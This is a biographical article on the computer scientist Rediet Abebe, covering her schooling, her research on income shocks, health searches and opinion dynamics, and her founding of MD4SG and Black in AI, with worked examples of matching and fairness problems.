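# Rediet Abebe: education, academic career and research on computing and inequality

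## Schooling in Addis Ababa and mathematics at Harvard and Cambridge

Rediet Abebe (born 1991) is an Ethiopian computer scientist who studies poverty, access to opportunity and the effects of automated decisions. She is a professor at the University of Tübingen and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany. In much of her work, she restates a question from social policy, such as which households should receive a subsidy, as a mathematical problem with an explicit goal. She studied pure mathematics at Harvard and the University of Cambridge before taking a doctorate in computer science at Cornell.

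Abebe grew up in Addis Ababa and followed the Ethiopian national curriculum at Nazareth School. In Quanta Magazine's *Rediet Abebe on Using Algorithms for Social Justice*, a podcast interview from April 2021, she traces her interest in mathematics to middle-school geometry. On weekends she would pick a statement and try to convince herself it was true using statements she already accepted. No one at school had told her that this was called a proof. After learning that professors do this for a living, she decided to become one, but the way Ethiopia allocated university places was an obstacle.

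### Assignment by score and preference

At the end of 12th grade, students sat a national exam and told the Ministry of Education which public universities and subjects they preferred. The ministry used the score and preferences to assign each student one university and one subject. Demand for medicine and engineering was very high, and by Abebe's account strong students tended to be placed in those subjects even if they had not listed them near the top. In *A Computer Scientist Who Tackles Inequality Through Algorithms*, a Quanta Magazine interview from the same month, she recalls panicking about this at around the age of 12, after realising that she was a high scorer. She wanted to study mathematics and was scared of blood, and she feared being assigned to medicine.

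The ministry's procedure is an algorithm, a precise procedure that turns inputs (scores and preferences) into an output (an assignment). Students know the ministry will act on what they write down, so they may have a reason to write something untrue. Mechanism design is the design of rules or algorithms that work well even when participants may misreport information to gain an advantage.

A small invented case shows the problem. Three students compete for three places, one each in law, economics and history.

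| Student | Exam score | True order of preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almaz | 90 | law, economics, history |
| Bekele | 80 | law, economics, history |
| Chaltu | 70 | economics, law, history |

Suppose the rule gives each place to the highest scorer who ranked it first, then fills any remaining places using second choices. If everyone is honest, Almaz gets law and Chaltu gets economics, because nobody else ranked economics first. Bekele gets history, his last choice, although he outscored Chaltu. If he falsely ranks economics first, his 80 beats her 70, so he gets economics and Chaltu gets history.

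A different rule removes the temptation to submit a false ranking. Students take turns in order of their scores, and each receives the remaining place they ranked highest. Almaz takes law, Bekele takes economics, and Chaltu takes history. A student's ranking affects only which remaining place they receive, not when their turn comes, so a false ranking can never help. Economists call such a rule strategy-proof.

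Ethiopia's actual rule may have resembled neither of these. If it did push high scorers into medicine regardless of how they ranked their choices, a student who dreaded medicine could avoid it by doing badly on the exam on purpose. Abebe looked for a way out of the system instead. In fifth or sixth grade, she worked out that American universities could offer full financial aid, that she would have to get into one of the top ones to receive it, and that a better high school would improve her chances. She won one of four scholarships that the International Community School of Addis Ababa, an expensive school for the children of diplomats and wealthy Ethiopians, gave local students each year after an exam and an interview. Looking back, she calls the plan ridiculous because so many things had to go right.

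### The project with the Ministry of Education

More than a decade after she left, Abebe was working with the ministry on the same assignment process. She told Quanta Magazine that the aim was to understand and inform how the ministry matches school leavers to public universities. One goal was that everyone should still get one of their top three choices. The other was that no student should arrive at a university where everybody else comes from the same region or is of the same gender. Ethnicity also matters in Ethiopia, which has over 80 ethnic groups and more than 70 mother tongues, according to WENR, a journal on international education.

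These goals can conflict. Suppose a university has 100 places, and 90 of the 100 strongest applicants who rank it first come from the surrounding region. A cap of 60 students from any one region would send 30 of them to a lower choice. People, not an algorithm, have to decide how much disappointment a given amount of mixing is worth. A new procedure would also have to work alongside affirmative action, which *Mapping student enrolment and admission eligibility for higher education in Ethiopia* (2024) describes as the country's policy tool for equity in university admission. Abebe stressed the harm that errors can do, because most students have no good alternative to the place they get, and the match determines how far from home they live and whether their university teaches what they want to learn.

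There is little evidence that any of this changed how students are assigned. In April 2021 Abebe said the project was in its beginning stages. A biographical note for a podcast episode from around that time, Radical Imagination's *Ethics of AI*, says her work "informed policy and practice" at the ministry but gives no example. In October 2024 the ministry was still placing students centrally and refusing all requests for changes, according to Addis Insight's *Ministry of Education Announces University Placements for 2024* (2024). A year later, allAfrica's *Ethiopia* reported that students would choose their universities and that institutions nobody selected might be put to other uses. That is a large change, but the minister presented it as part of a wider reform of quality and accountability, and the ministry does not appear to have announced an algorithm from Abebe's project.

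The problem has also changed since she first described it. Researchers at the Center for Global Development argue that two decades of university expansion left Ethiopia with more places than it could properly fill, which encouraged the government to overlook cheating in the exams. Berhanu Nega, a new minister who took over in 2021, set out to stop the cheating. When the present university-based exam began, 3.2 percent of candidates passed. Four years later, Kana Television's *Ethiopia's Grade 12 Pass Rate Is Four Times Higher* reported a pass rate of 12.8 percent, or 70,544 of 550,210 candidates. If only those who pass go on to placement, as in 2024, a better matching rule would help about one candidate in eight.

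### Harvard and the Cambridge public schools

Abebe arrived at Harvard in August 2009, a few days before term, to earn money cleaning dormitories. She had 40 dollars and the dining halls were closed. She has said the experience made her feel like a second-class student, and that she was angry about it.

She majored in mathematics, but her undergraduate research extended to physics and public health. She co-authored a paper on coupling spins over long distances, which *Physical Review X* published in 2012, and another comparing breast cancer screening, incidence and mortality across US counties, which *JAMA Internal Medicine* published in 2015, after she had graduated.

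Abebe also joined the student newspaper, *The Harvard Crimson*, and covered the public schools of Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Cambridge School Test Scores Below Target* (Abebe and Groopman, 2009) reported that the district had been labeled "in need of improvement" for the first time, based on the previous spring's state tests. In mathematics, the district scored 74.2 on the state's performance index, against a target of 84.3. White and Asian students in the district did better than the state average, while Black, Hispanic and low-income students fell far below it. Among seventh-graders, 62 percent of White students and 18 percent of Black students were proficient or better in mathematics. In English, the figures were 79 and 44 percent.

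Abebe later described this achievement gap as Black, Latino, low-income, disabled and immigrant pupils performing two to four grades below their classmates. The 2009 article gives proficiency rates, which do not convert into grade levels, so it only broadly supports that figure.

Abebe was struck that a lack of money did not explain the problems in Cambridge's schools. The district spent about $25,000 a year on each pupil, roughly $10,000 more than Boston. In Ethiopia, she had attributed such problems to scarcity: "I could see why it was that way," she says in What's Out Addis' *Rediet Abebe; trailblazing ahead*.

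The same beat introduced her to mechanism design. Abebe's *School Assigning Process Criticized* covered a November 2009 discussion of how the city assigned children to schools. The Harvard Crimson (2009) reported that one family had listed three popular schools close to home, and their son had ended up at the school furthest away. Other families had reportedly learned to put a less popular school first. This is Bekele's trick, and the city's algorithm, known as "first choice maximization", encouraged it for much the same reason.

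Parag Pathak, an economist at MIT, proposed a strategy-proof replacement based on swapping seats. Children who already had a place at their true favourite would keep it, and the others could ask for a trade. Pathak also questioned the district's claim that 87 percent of pupils got their first choice, because the first choices families stated might not have been their real ones. Similarly, in the invented example, the records after Bekele's lie would show that two of three students got their first choice, when only Almaz truly did.

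Abebe later remembered the episode differently from how she reported it at the time. In the 2021 podcast she recalled Pathak showing that the algorithm unintentionally caused discrimination, because it favoured nearby schools in a segregated city. Her 2009 article was about strategic ranking, and in it she wrote that the proposal would not directly affect racial and socioeconomic imbalances. Ten months later, in a review of the School Committee's year for The Harvard Crimson, she reported that several committee members thought the system ended up assigning children by neighbourhood and so failed to produce the intended mixed schools. She may have merged the two accounts in memory. By the time of that review, the committee had mostly shelved Pathak's proposal. One member, Nancy Tauber, told her that the subject was complicated because "at the end of the day it talks about race and class."

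Abebe reported on the story for more than sixteen months. *Young Proposes Middle School Policy* described the superintendent's plan to narrow the gap through teacher evaluation and collaboration, and *Cambridge Schools Consider Reforms* covered a March 2011 proposal to create separate middle schools.

### Part III and the move to computer science

As an undergraduate, Abebe did not see how to combine the schools and the mathematics in one career, so she chose mathematics, with "the other stuff" as a hobby. She was accepted to a doctoral programme in mathematics but deferred it to spend a year in England. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Cambridge Scholarships 2013* (2013) lists her as one of four Harvard seniors who won scholarships to the University of Cambridge. Her scholarship made her the Governor William Shirley Scholar at Pembroke College for 2013–14. She took Part III of the Mathematical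 Tripos, an intensive one-year master's-level course, in pure mathematics under Imre Leader.

During that year she decided to do her doctorate in computer science. She had followed Pathak's work and heard a talk by Alvin Roth, who shared a Nobel prize for work on matching problems such as school choice, so she knew that people applied mathematics to questions like hers. But Pathak and Roth were economists, and she was not. She liked graph theory, the mathematics of points and the links between them, and in network science the points could be people. She also wanted to work with data, and thought that would be easier in a computer science department. László Babai of the University of Chicago, with whom she had spent a couple of summers, helped her through the change, although his own research was quite different.

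She explains what the field offered through the example of a government with a fixed budget for income subsidies. A computer scientist has to write down what the government wants to achieve and which limits of fairness or cost it accepts, then design an algorithm. The next step is to try to prove that the algorithm finds the best possible allocation or comes within a known distance of it. Abebe could therefore keep writing the kind of proofs she had liked since middle school while working on a question about poverty.

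Nearly everything known about Abebe's motives comes from her, mostly from interviews she gave after the combination had become her career. She was telling the story of the Cambridge schools by September 2018, in a talk called *Can Algorithms Reduce Inequality?* (2018), and her later versions agree with it in outline. Her newspaper articles show that she cared about the schools at the time, but not that they led her to computer science. By her own account, she only saw the connection after Harvard. Steven Strogatz, the Cornell mathematician who hosted the Quanta Magazine podcast, provides some outside evidence that she was not leaving mathematics for lack of ability. He remembers that her application to Cornell came with letters from some of the world's leading mathematicians praising her talent for abstract work.

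Her degrees run in this order:

| Year | Degree | University |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | Bachelor's, mathematics | Harvard |
| 2014 | Master of Advanced Study, pure mathematics | Cambridge |
| 2016 | Master's, applied mathematics | Harvard |
| 2018 | Master's | Cornell |
| 2019 | Doctorate, computer science | Cornell |

Sources disagree about when Abebe completed her second Harvard degree. *Abebe highlighted by Cornell Chronicle*, from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), dates it to 2016, while Facebook's 2017 fellowship profile, *Rediet Abebe*, says she completed it before Cornell. Strogatz also thought she had already been a graduate student somewhere when she applied. She may have done the work before moving to Cornell, with Harvard conferring the degree later. Some profiles also say she first came to the United States in 2015, which cannot be right because by then she had graduated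 from Harvard and spent a year in England.

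## Doctoral research at Cornell on poverty, health and opinion

Abebe arrived at Cornell in 2015 and took her doctorate under Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist who works on algorithms and networks. She was then the only Black doctoral student in computer science on the Ithaca campus, according to What's Out Addis. Her thesis, "Designing Algorithms for Social Good", dates from 2019. In her 2018 research statement, *Computational Perspectives on Social Good and Access to Opportunity*, she described her subject as "under-explored facets of inequality". In the abstract of a later talk, published by the Columbia College Student Council, she gave income shocks, unequal access to health information, and social segregation as examples. She also wrote on other subjects at Cornell, and the CSAuthors bibliography lists a 2018 paper on viral marketing and another on predicting new links in networks.

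### Income shocks and the risk of ruin

An income shock is a sudden loss of income or an unexpected expense, such as a job loss or a medical bill. American assistance programmes mostly ignore shocks and base eligibility on income. Two families with the same income can face very different risks if one has a sick child and an old car. In *Subsidy Allocations in the Presence of Income Shocks*, Abebe, Kleinberg and Weinberg (2020) asked how a planner with a fixed budget should help families when their shocks differ. They borrowed their model from insurance mathematics, where it describes the risk that an insurer runs out of money.

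Each household starts with a reserve, u, and gains a net income, c, per unit of time. Net income means earnings minus ordinary expenses. Shocks arrive at random moments, β of them per unit of time on average, and their average size is μ. At time t the household therefore has:

reserve = u + ct − (the total of all shocks so far)

Ruin happens if the reserve falls below zero, which in practice could mean eviction, poor health or a lost job. The ruin probability is the chance that this ever happens.

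Shocks cost the household βμ per unit of time on average. If its income is lower than that, it will eventually be ruined. If its income is higher, a bad run of shocks can still ruin it, but it may also avoid ruin forever. For a household with no reserve, the ruin probability is βμ/c, which depends on the average size of the shocks but not on how much they vary.

The planner can spend the budget on income subsidies, which raise c permanently, or on wealth subsidies, which raise u once. The paper compares two objectives. A min-sum planner tries to minimize the number of ruined households, weighting each by the social cost of its ruin. A min-max planner tries to lower the ruin probability of the household most at risk.

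These planners can disagree about whom to help first. In an invented example, households P and Q have no reserves. P has an income of 2 and average losses of 1, so its ruin probability is 0.50. Q has an income of 4 and average losses of 2.4, so its ruin probability is 0.60. The min-max planner starts with Q because its ruin probability is higher. If both ruins are equally costly, the min-sum planner compares how fast a little extra income would lower each probability. That rate is βμ/c², or 0.25 for P and 0.15 for Q, so the min-sum planner starts with P. If P's average losses were only 0.4, its rate would be 0.10, and the min-sum planner would start with Q, although Q has twice the income.

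Under both objectives, the planner ranks the households and gives money to the one at the top until its score drops to that of the second, then to both until they match the third, and so on until the budget runs out. Abebe and colleagues proved that this procedure is optimal for households without reserves. They also proved that the orders by income, by ruin probability and by the min-sum score can be exact reverses of one another. With n households, ranking by income alone can do worse than the best allocation by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of n. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any actual income-tested programme has gone badly wrong.

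### Why the form of aid matters

In her 2021 interview with Quanta Magazine, Abebe also highlighted the result that the people who should get a one-time payment can be completely different from those who should get monthly support. In her slides for a 2020 talk, *Modeling the Dynamics of Poverty*, she described the two priority orders as "fully reversed".

An illustration with invented households shows how this can happen. Suppose that shocks arrive at an average rate of 1 and that their sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which means many small shocks and a few large ones. For an income above 1, the standard formula is:

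ruin probability = (1/c) × exp(−(1 − 1/c)u)

With no reserve this reduces to 1/c, in agreement with the paper's βμ/c.

| Household | Reserve | Income | Ruin probability | Cut from 1 unit of wealth | Cut from 0.2 of extra income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B | 4 | 1.1 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

A min-sum planner who weighs both households equally should give the wealth to A and the income to B. A earns twice what it loses to shocks, so its main risk is a shock that comes before it has saved anything, and a single payment removes much of that risk. B has savings but gains only 0.1 per unit of time after average shocks, so more savings would mostly delay running out of money, while 0.2 of extra income would triple its average gain.

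B's savings also make the extra income more useful, because they give it time to build up. Without savings, the same 0.2 would cut B's ruin probability by only 0.14. A programme that gave monthly support only to households without savings would exclude B, although B gains far more from that support than A does.

The table cannot show which form of aid is better value, because a permanent income increase of 0.2 per unit of time costs more than one unit of wealth after five units of time. The objective matters here too, since a min-max planner would give the unit of wealth to B, which starts at greater risk.

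The problem gets harder when some households lose more to shocks, on average, than they earn. Their ruin probability is 1, and a subsidy lowers it only if it is large enough to lift their income above their average losses. The planner must therefore decide which households to subsidize enough to cross that threshold. Abebe and colleagues proved that finding the exact min-sum answer is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their algorithm can get as close to the best answer as the planner wants, but closer answers take longer to compute. The min-max version stays easy because the planner can guess a target probability, add up the cost of bringing every household down to it, and adjust the guess.

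All of this assumes that the planner knows each household's income, reserve and shocks. The authors acknowledge that reserves are hard to measure, especially when they consist of relatives who would help in an emergency. They also assume that income is steady, which suits a shock like a parking fine better than the permanent loss of a job, and that households never change how they spend or invest. The model counts ruin in fifty years as much as ruin next month, and it treats each household's shocks as independent, although one family's unpaid debt can be another's lost income. *Allocating Stimulus Checks in Times of Crisis* (2021) addresses this last problem by modeling people as part of a financial network.

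Abebe told Quanta Magazine that the results had been useful in discussions with people in policy and nonprofit organisations, but she named no programme that had changed its rules. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025), which she co-authored, still cites the model.

### Which events predict poverty

The subsidy model takes the shocks as given, but in another study Abebe looked at which adverse life events predict that someone will become poor. For men, contact with the criminal justice system, including being stopped by the police or being the victim of a crime, was very predictive. For women, financial shocks such as a drop in income, a major expense or a cut in benefits were much more predictive. According to the abstract of her talk *What Can Algorithms Tell Us About Inequality?*, she based her analysis of shocks and poverty on a longitudinal survey, which questions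 the same people repeatedly.

Neither the interview nor the abstract gives the number of respondents or the accuracy of the predictions, so it is hard to judge how large the difference between men and women was. Abebe said that predicting what leads someone into poverty is very hard. Police stops could also harm women as much as men but predict poverty less well among women because fewer women are stopped. If the police stop 20 in every 100 men but only one in every 100 women, a stop can help to predict poverty for at most one woman in 100. Stops may also be more common in neighbourhoods where people were already likely to become poor.

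### Health searches in Africa

People may be less willing to answer a survey about HIV than one about their bills. Abebe gave HIV stigma as an example in an interview with the Center for Data Innovation, saying that without a good measure of it, policymakers may struggle to support the people it affects. The searches people type in private could substitute for surveys. Abebe started this project as an intern at Microsoft, according to MIT Technology Review.

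In *Using Search Queries to Understand Health Information Needs in Africa*, Abebe, Hill and colleagues (2018) analysed Bing searches from all 54 African countries between January 2016 and June 2017. The paper appeared at a conference in 2019. They collected every search that contained "HIV" or "AIDS" and built similar collections for malaria and tuberculosis. As a check, they compared the searches with disease rates. Countries with higher HIV rates also had a larger share of searches about HIV (rank correlation 0.71). The correlation was weaker for tuberculosis (0.46) and malaria (0.40).

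They then used a topic model, a statistical method for grouping words that tend to occur in the same searches. It produced 100 topics for HIV and 50 for each of the other diseases, and a health expert labelled them. One HIV topic, "natural cure", included the words moringa, garlic and lemon. Others covered symptoms, drugs, breastfeeding and stigma.

Women searched relatively more about breastfeeding, and men about news of a cure. Users aged 35 to 49 showed more interest than younger users in both natural cures and drugs. These differences were small, and the largest correlation with gender or age was about 0.13. The pattern for stigma was stronger. Searches about stigma made up a larger share of HIV searches in countries where more people had HIV (a correlation of 0.47), and they were nearly twice as common in Botswana as in Lesotho, although about 22 percent of adults had HIV in both.

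The finding about the quality of search results is probably the most useful one for a health agency. The team took the 30 most typical searches for each HIV topic and collected the first link Bing returned for each search. Three research assistants with graduate training in medicine or public health rated these pages from 1 to 5.

| Topic | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Natural cure | 1.45 |
| Drugs | 3.99 |
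| Stigma | 4.22 |
| Breastfeeding | 4.36 |

People who searched for natural cures also clicked on fewer links and spent less time on the results. Abebe and colleagues could not tell whether these people were a different kind of user, found what they wanted faster, or gave up on poor pages. Good pages may also be scarce. On the World Health Organization's website, natural-cure searches returned about 46,600 pages on average, while drug searches returned about 305,500. The researchers suggested that search engines could highlight links to reliable pages for natural-cure searches.

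The sample is the main weakness. Only 31 percent of Africans had internet access, and only a fraction of those used Bing. The keywords were English, so the HIV data exclude French speakers who searched for "VIH" or "sida". Other researchers cannot easily repeat the work because the search records belong to Microsoft.

The topic labels also need careful interpretation. The typical words for "stigma" include "ethical", "legal", "workplace" and "pdf", which students and employers could have searched for as easily as people who feel stigmatised. The malaria topic labelled "epidemiology", which accounted for 17 percent of malaria searches, contains "song", "download" and "mp3", so some of those users were evidently looking for music.

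### Changing how easily people are persuaded

Abebe and Kleinberg also worked on opinion dynamics, mathematical models of how people's opinions change as they influence one another. Abebe, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion*, gave each person an innate opinion between 0 and 1 and a resistance, α. In every round, each person updates:

new opinion = α × innate opinion + (1 − α) × average opinion of neighbours

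Someone with a resistance of 1 never moves, and someone close to 0 mostly follows their neighbours. After enough rounds the opinions settle down.

Earlier researchers had studied which people's opinions to change in order to shift the sum of everyone's opinions, while Abebe and her co-authors studied which people's susceptibility to persuasion to change. *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (2019), a review of the field, calls the mathematical study of this question novel, though psychologists had long been interested in susceptibility.

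A three-person example from the paper shows how large the effect can be. Everyone knows everyone else, and all three have a resistance of 0.1. One person has an innate opinion of 1 and the other two have 0. Their final opinions add up to 1. If the first person becomes completely resistant, the total rises to 2.64 out of a possible 3, although nobody's innate opinion has changed.

For the case where the planner may change everyone's resistance, the 2018 paper offered an algorithm that finds the best total efficiently. Its proof mistakenly assumed that the problem was convex, roughly meaning shaped like a bowl, so that going downhill always leads to the lowest point. In *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion via Non-Convex Local Search*, Abebe, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed that the problem is not convex in general and acknowledged that the first version had overlooked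 this.

The main result still holds, but for a different reason. Whenever the resistance settings are not the best possible, switching one person's resistance from one extreme to the other can improve the total. An algorithm can therefore switch people one by one until no switch helps. To minimise the total, it can start with everyone at their highest resistance, so that nobody needs to be switched more than once. The new method handled networks of up to about 65 million people.

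If the planner can change only a limited number of people, the problem is NP-hard. The 2018 paper used a greedy method, which picks whoever adds most at each step. Such methods often have a guarantee on the quality of the result if each new person adds less than the one before, but that condition fails even in the three-person case. After the first change, making the second person almost fully compliant adds 0.168 to the total, and doing the same to the third adds 0.191.

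The experiments in the 2018 paper are less convincing than the corrected theory. One used a Twitter network of 548 people and their opinions about elections in Delhi. The innate opinions added up to 347, and the algorithm's minimum and maximum totals were 117 and 364. But the final opinions people expressed added up to 367, more than the maximum. Either the model does not describe how these people influenced one another, or the algorithm missed the true maximum.

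It does seem to have missed the true maximum in another test. With random innate opinions on the same network, the paper reports a maximum of 270. The experiment's rules allowed making everyone completely resistant, which would have kept the total at 289, the sum of the innate opinions. The convexity mistake may be the cause.

The authors also guessed some inputs, treating each person's first expressed opinion as innate and drawing the resistance values at random because nobody had measured them. The paper is less closely linked to inequality than the other studies. It lists public health campaigns among the possible uses, along with product marketing and the success of political candidates.

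### Scholarships, awards and the degree

Abebe received a Google Generation Scholarship in 2016 and a Facebook fellowship in 2017. The Facebook fellowship helped pay for the work on subsidies. According to the Simons Foundation, her thesis won the dissertation award of SIGKDD, the data-mining group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and an honorable mention for the equivalent award from SIGecom, the ACM's group for economics and computation.

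Abebe was the first Black woman to earn a doctorate in computer science at Cornell. She graduated on 21 December 2019, when she was already a Junior Fellow at Harvard, according to Harvard SEAS's *Abebe will be first black woman to receive computer science Ph.D*. Some profiles date the doctorate to 2018, the year of her Cornell master's degree.

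## Research networks and her view of what computing can change

In autumn 2016, early in her second year at Cornell, Abebe started an online reading group called Mechanism Design for Social Good (MD4SG) with Kira Goldner, a doctoral student at the University of Washington. According to MD4SG's *About Us*, the group had 12 members, mostly graduate students, and junior researchers chose the readings on topics such as housing, healthcare and inequality.

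### The problems MD4SG chose

In *Mechanism Design for Social Good*, Abebe and Goldner (2018) explained that the group was looking for problems where algorithms and mechanism design could improve people's access to opportunity, but where researchers had so far made little use of them. The paper covers developing countries, online labour markets and housing, and mostly describes other people's work.

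The authors saw missing data as a central obstacle in developing countries. Viral crop diseases cause hunger and poverty, but governments often learn of outbreaks too late. A project at Makerere University in Uganda asks farmers and others to photograph cassava plants with their phones. Pictures from remote places are especially valuable and take the most effort to get, so the project has to design rewards that encourage people to send those pictures and report honestly.

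They were interested in online labour markets because a platform's small decisions can affect discrimination. The platform decides whether employers see a worker's name, photo or past wages, and which side can start a conversation. It also records what happens next, so researchers can test a change, such as hiding wage history, far more easily than in an ordinary job market.

Housing posed an old mathematical problem that nobody had fully solved. A common way to assign homes without prices is to draw a random order and let each family pick in turn. This is the turn-taking rule from the invented university example, with a lottery in place of exam scores, and families again have no reason to lie. But it can be unfair. In another invented case, three families compete for homes A, B and C, and all six possible orders are equally likely.

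| Family | Order of preference | Chance of first choice | Chance of last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B, C | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | A, C, B | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | B, A, C | 5/6 | 1/6 |

Families 1 and 3 both want to avoid home C, but family 1 is twice as likely to get it. If family 1 likes B almost as much as A, it would prefer family 3's chances, but it can't get them by misreporting its ranking. A rule from 1979 avoids this kind of envy, but families can gain by misreporting under it. Abebe and Goldner listed as an open question how to design a rule that is fair and efficient and gives families no reason to misreport. Designing such a rule for waiting lists is even harder, because a family that turns down one home may get a better one later.

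The paper also cited a warning from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks that automated tools for allocating housing can deepen inequality if officials use them carelessly, and that they do nothing about the shortage of homes. Abebe discussed that problem at greater length two years later.

### From reading group to conference

The first MD4SG workshop took place at MIT on 26 June 2017, alongside the ACM's main conference on economics and computation. Irene Lo and Ana-Andreea Stoica then joined as organisers. By 2018 the network had added five reading groups, according to EAAMO, the organisation that MD4SG became. Lo, by then at Stanford, chaired the third workshop with Abebe in 2019.

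A fourth workshop in 2020 drew more than 130 submissions. In Columbia University's *Mechanism Design for Social Good Started as a Reading Group*, Stoica says a conference was started because of this growth and because research combining computer science with economics, sociology or law needed a venue. The first ACM Conference on Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization (EAAMO) met online in October 2021, with Stoica, Abebe and Lo as programme chairs.

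Goldner stepped down as an organiser in 2018, although she later served on the conference's executive committee. Abebe left the leadership in 2022. In 2024 the network and the conference merged under the EAAMO name, and the working groups became EAAMO Bridges. Sera Linardi was the first executive director until her term ended in 2025, and EAAMO names no successor among its current organisers. Stoica remains in the organisation as director of finances.

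The organisation is still active, though its founders no longer run it. Its conference was held in Pittsburgh in November 2025 and in Munich from 5 to 7 November 2026, and the EAAMO working groups were recruiting new members for autumn 2026. Current groups study subjects including household finance, the environment, inequality and Indigenous communities in the Americas. Mechanism design is now one of many methods, and EAAMO's 2026 *Call for Participation* also invited work on machine learning, human-computer interaction and the place of these technologies in society.

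EAAMO counts more than 3,000 members in 50 countries, up from about 2,000 in 2021. The number who do research together is probably smaller, since the working groups in 2021 ranged from 15 people to a little over 100.

### Black in AI

Abebe's other network grew out of a count by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who saw six Black people, including herself, at the 2016 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in Barcelona. Black in AI puts attendance at 5,500 and the MacArthur Foundation's *Strengthening AI Diversity* gives 8,500, so by either figure her count was about one in a thousand attendees. Gebru later became a prominent critic of the AI industry and won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026).

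Black in AI was founded in 2017, although some sources say 2016. By the organisation's own account, Gebru and Abebe discussed the idea in late 2016, founded the group in 2017 and completed its registration as a nonprofit in 2018. The MacArthur Foundation says it started as an email thread and also credits Devin Guillory and others, so more people were involved than short profiles suggest.

The first Black in AI workshop ran for four hours on the afternoon of 8 December 2017, during NeurIPS in Long Beach, California. Abebe and Gebru were two of its five organisers. Presenters had to be Black researchers but did not need to be the first author of the work, according to Microsoft Research's *Black in AI Workshop @ NIPS 2017* (2017). NeurIPS had sold out, but people could attend the workshop without a conference ticket. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who attended, was the only Black engineer at her startup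 and was thinking of leaving the field. She told the MacArthur Foundation that she would probably not have stayed without the workshop. She later began a doctorate at Berkeley.

Black in AI also paid for researchers to travel, but when the conference met in Canada in 2019, the workshop's organiser, Victor Silva, said that 24 academics from Africa and South America had been refused visas.

The annual workshops continued until December 2024. In June 2025, Black in AI announced in *BAI's NeurIPS Workshop and Travel Grant Program* (2025) that it would pause both the workshop and the travel grants for that year while it reviewed their long-term effect. By then it had given over $2 million to more than 600 researchers. Its list of articles, which runs to May 2026, includes one about a new board member but none about restarting the workshop. Abebe is not among the directors and advisers it now lists.

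#### The academic programme

Abebe also led a programme for Black students applying to graduate school. Moses Namara, a computer scientist from Uganda, co-created it in 2018 and ran it with her, according to Daily Monitor's *Namara helps students of colour get careers in Artificial Intelligence*. The programme paired applicants with mentors, held information sessions and helped with application costs. It also shared documents explaining how admissions work, which applicants from less connected universities might not otherwise see.

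The mentoring programme began with five participants, and nearly 250 applicants received some support in 2019–20. The Daily Monitor reported that 200 of the first 400 people mentored had won places on competitive AI programmes. It is unclear how much the mentoring contributed, because nobody appears to have compared them with similar applicants who had no mentor, and people who look for mentoring may be unusually determined.

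The programme also tried to change admissions. Black in AI says it helped persuade more than 20 leading institutions, including Berkeley, to drop the GRE, a standardised test for graduate applicants, from their computer science requirements. In one year, 13 Black students entered Berkeley's computer science doctorate, eight of whom had been through the programme. Abebe told the MacArthur Foundation that dropping the test had brought improvements "across the board, not just for Black applicants". She gave no figures, and the foundation had funded Black in AI, so its profile is not independent evidence. Mentoring and the new admissions rules also began at the same time at Berkeley, so their effects are hard to separate.

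### Four roles for computing

By 2020, many computer scientists were trying to make automated decisions fairer, and critics were asking whether this was the right place to intervene. A university could adjust an algorithm to admit equal shares of rich and poor applicants and believe it had dealt with inequality, while the cause, bad high schools in poor neighbourhoods, remained. The technical fix might even take the place of a better remedy.

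In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Abebe, Barocas and colleagues accepted much of this criticism. They rejected the idea that technology can solve injustice by itself, but argued that computing research can still help people who want fundamental change, and described four ways it could.

Computing can serve as a diagnostic by measuring a problem. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial facial analysis systems and found that they performed much worse on women and people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements, and further research and advocacy led some governments to restrict facial recognition. The danger is that people aim for the measure instead of fixing the problem. Under a US guideline, for instance, hiring looks suspect if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of another's. An employer that hires half of its male applicants could hire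 just over 40 percent of the women to meet the guideline, then stop looking for other kinds of discrimination.

Computing can act as a formalizer because an algorithm needs an exact goal, so somebody has to say what a vague policy means. Many American courts use software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. At a bail hearing, the legal concern is whether the defendant will flee or hurt someone, but the software may predict any missed court date. Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would miss a hearing, 18 because they had no transport or mistook the date and two because they had fled. A score that counts all 20 makes the group look ten times as likely to flee as it is. Because the definition has to be written down, people can see this choice and argue about it. The paper also cites Abebe's income-shock model, in which two reasonable goals can rank households in opposite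 orders.

**Rebuttal.** Computing can show that a promise is impossible to keep. The paper's best example is a theorem about risk scores, which two of its authors, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, had helped to prove. Suppose a tool labels people high or low risk. In both of two groups, 60 percent of those labelled high risk are later arrested again, as are 20 percent of those labelled low risk. The labels therefore mean the same thing for everyone, a property known as calibration. With invented groups of 100 people each, the results could be:

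| | Group X | Group Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled high risk | 75 | 25 |
| Labelled low risk | 25 | 75 |
| Arrested again | 50 | 30 |
| Not arrested again | 50 | 70 |
| Not arrested again, but labelled high risk | 30 | 10 |

Among people who are not arrested again, the tool wrongly labels 60 percent of group X as high risk (30 of 50) but 14 percent of group Y (10 of 70). The theorem shows that when the groups' arrest rates differ, no calibrated score can equalise all such error rates unless it predicts perfectly. A better algorithm cannot remove the conflict, and neither can a human judge who estimates the same probabilities. If the arrest rates differ because police watch one group more closely, the remedy has to come from outside the software.

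A rebuttal can also backfire if critics object only that a tool is inaccurate, because its makers can then improve it and continue. The writer Nabil Hassein argued, for example, that a facial recognition system that identified Black people perfectly could make police surveillance more oppressive.

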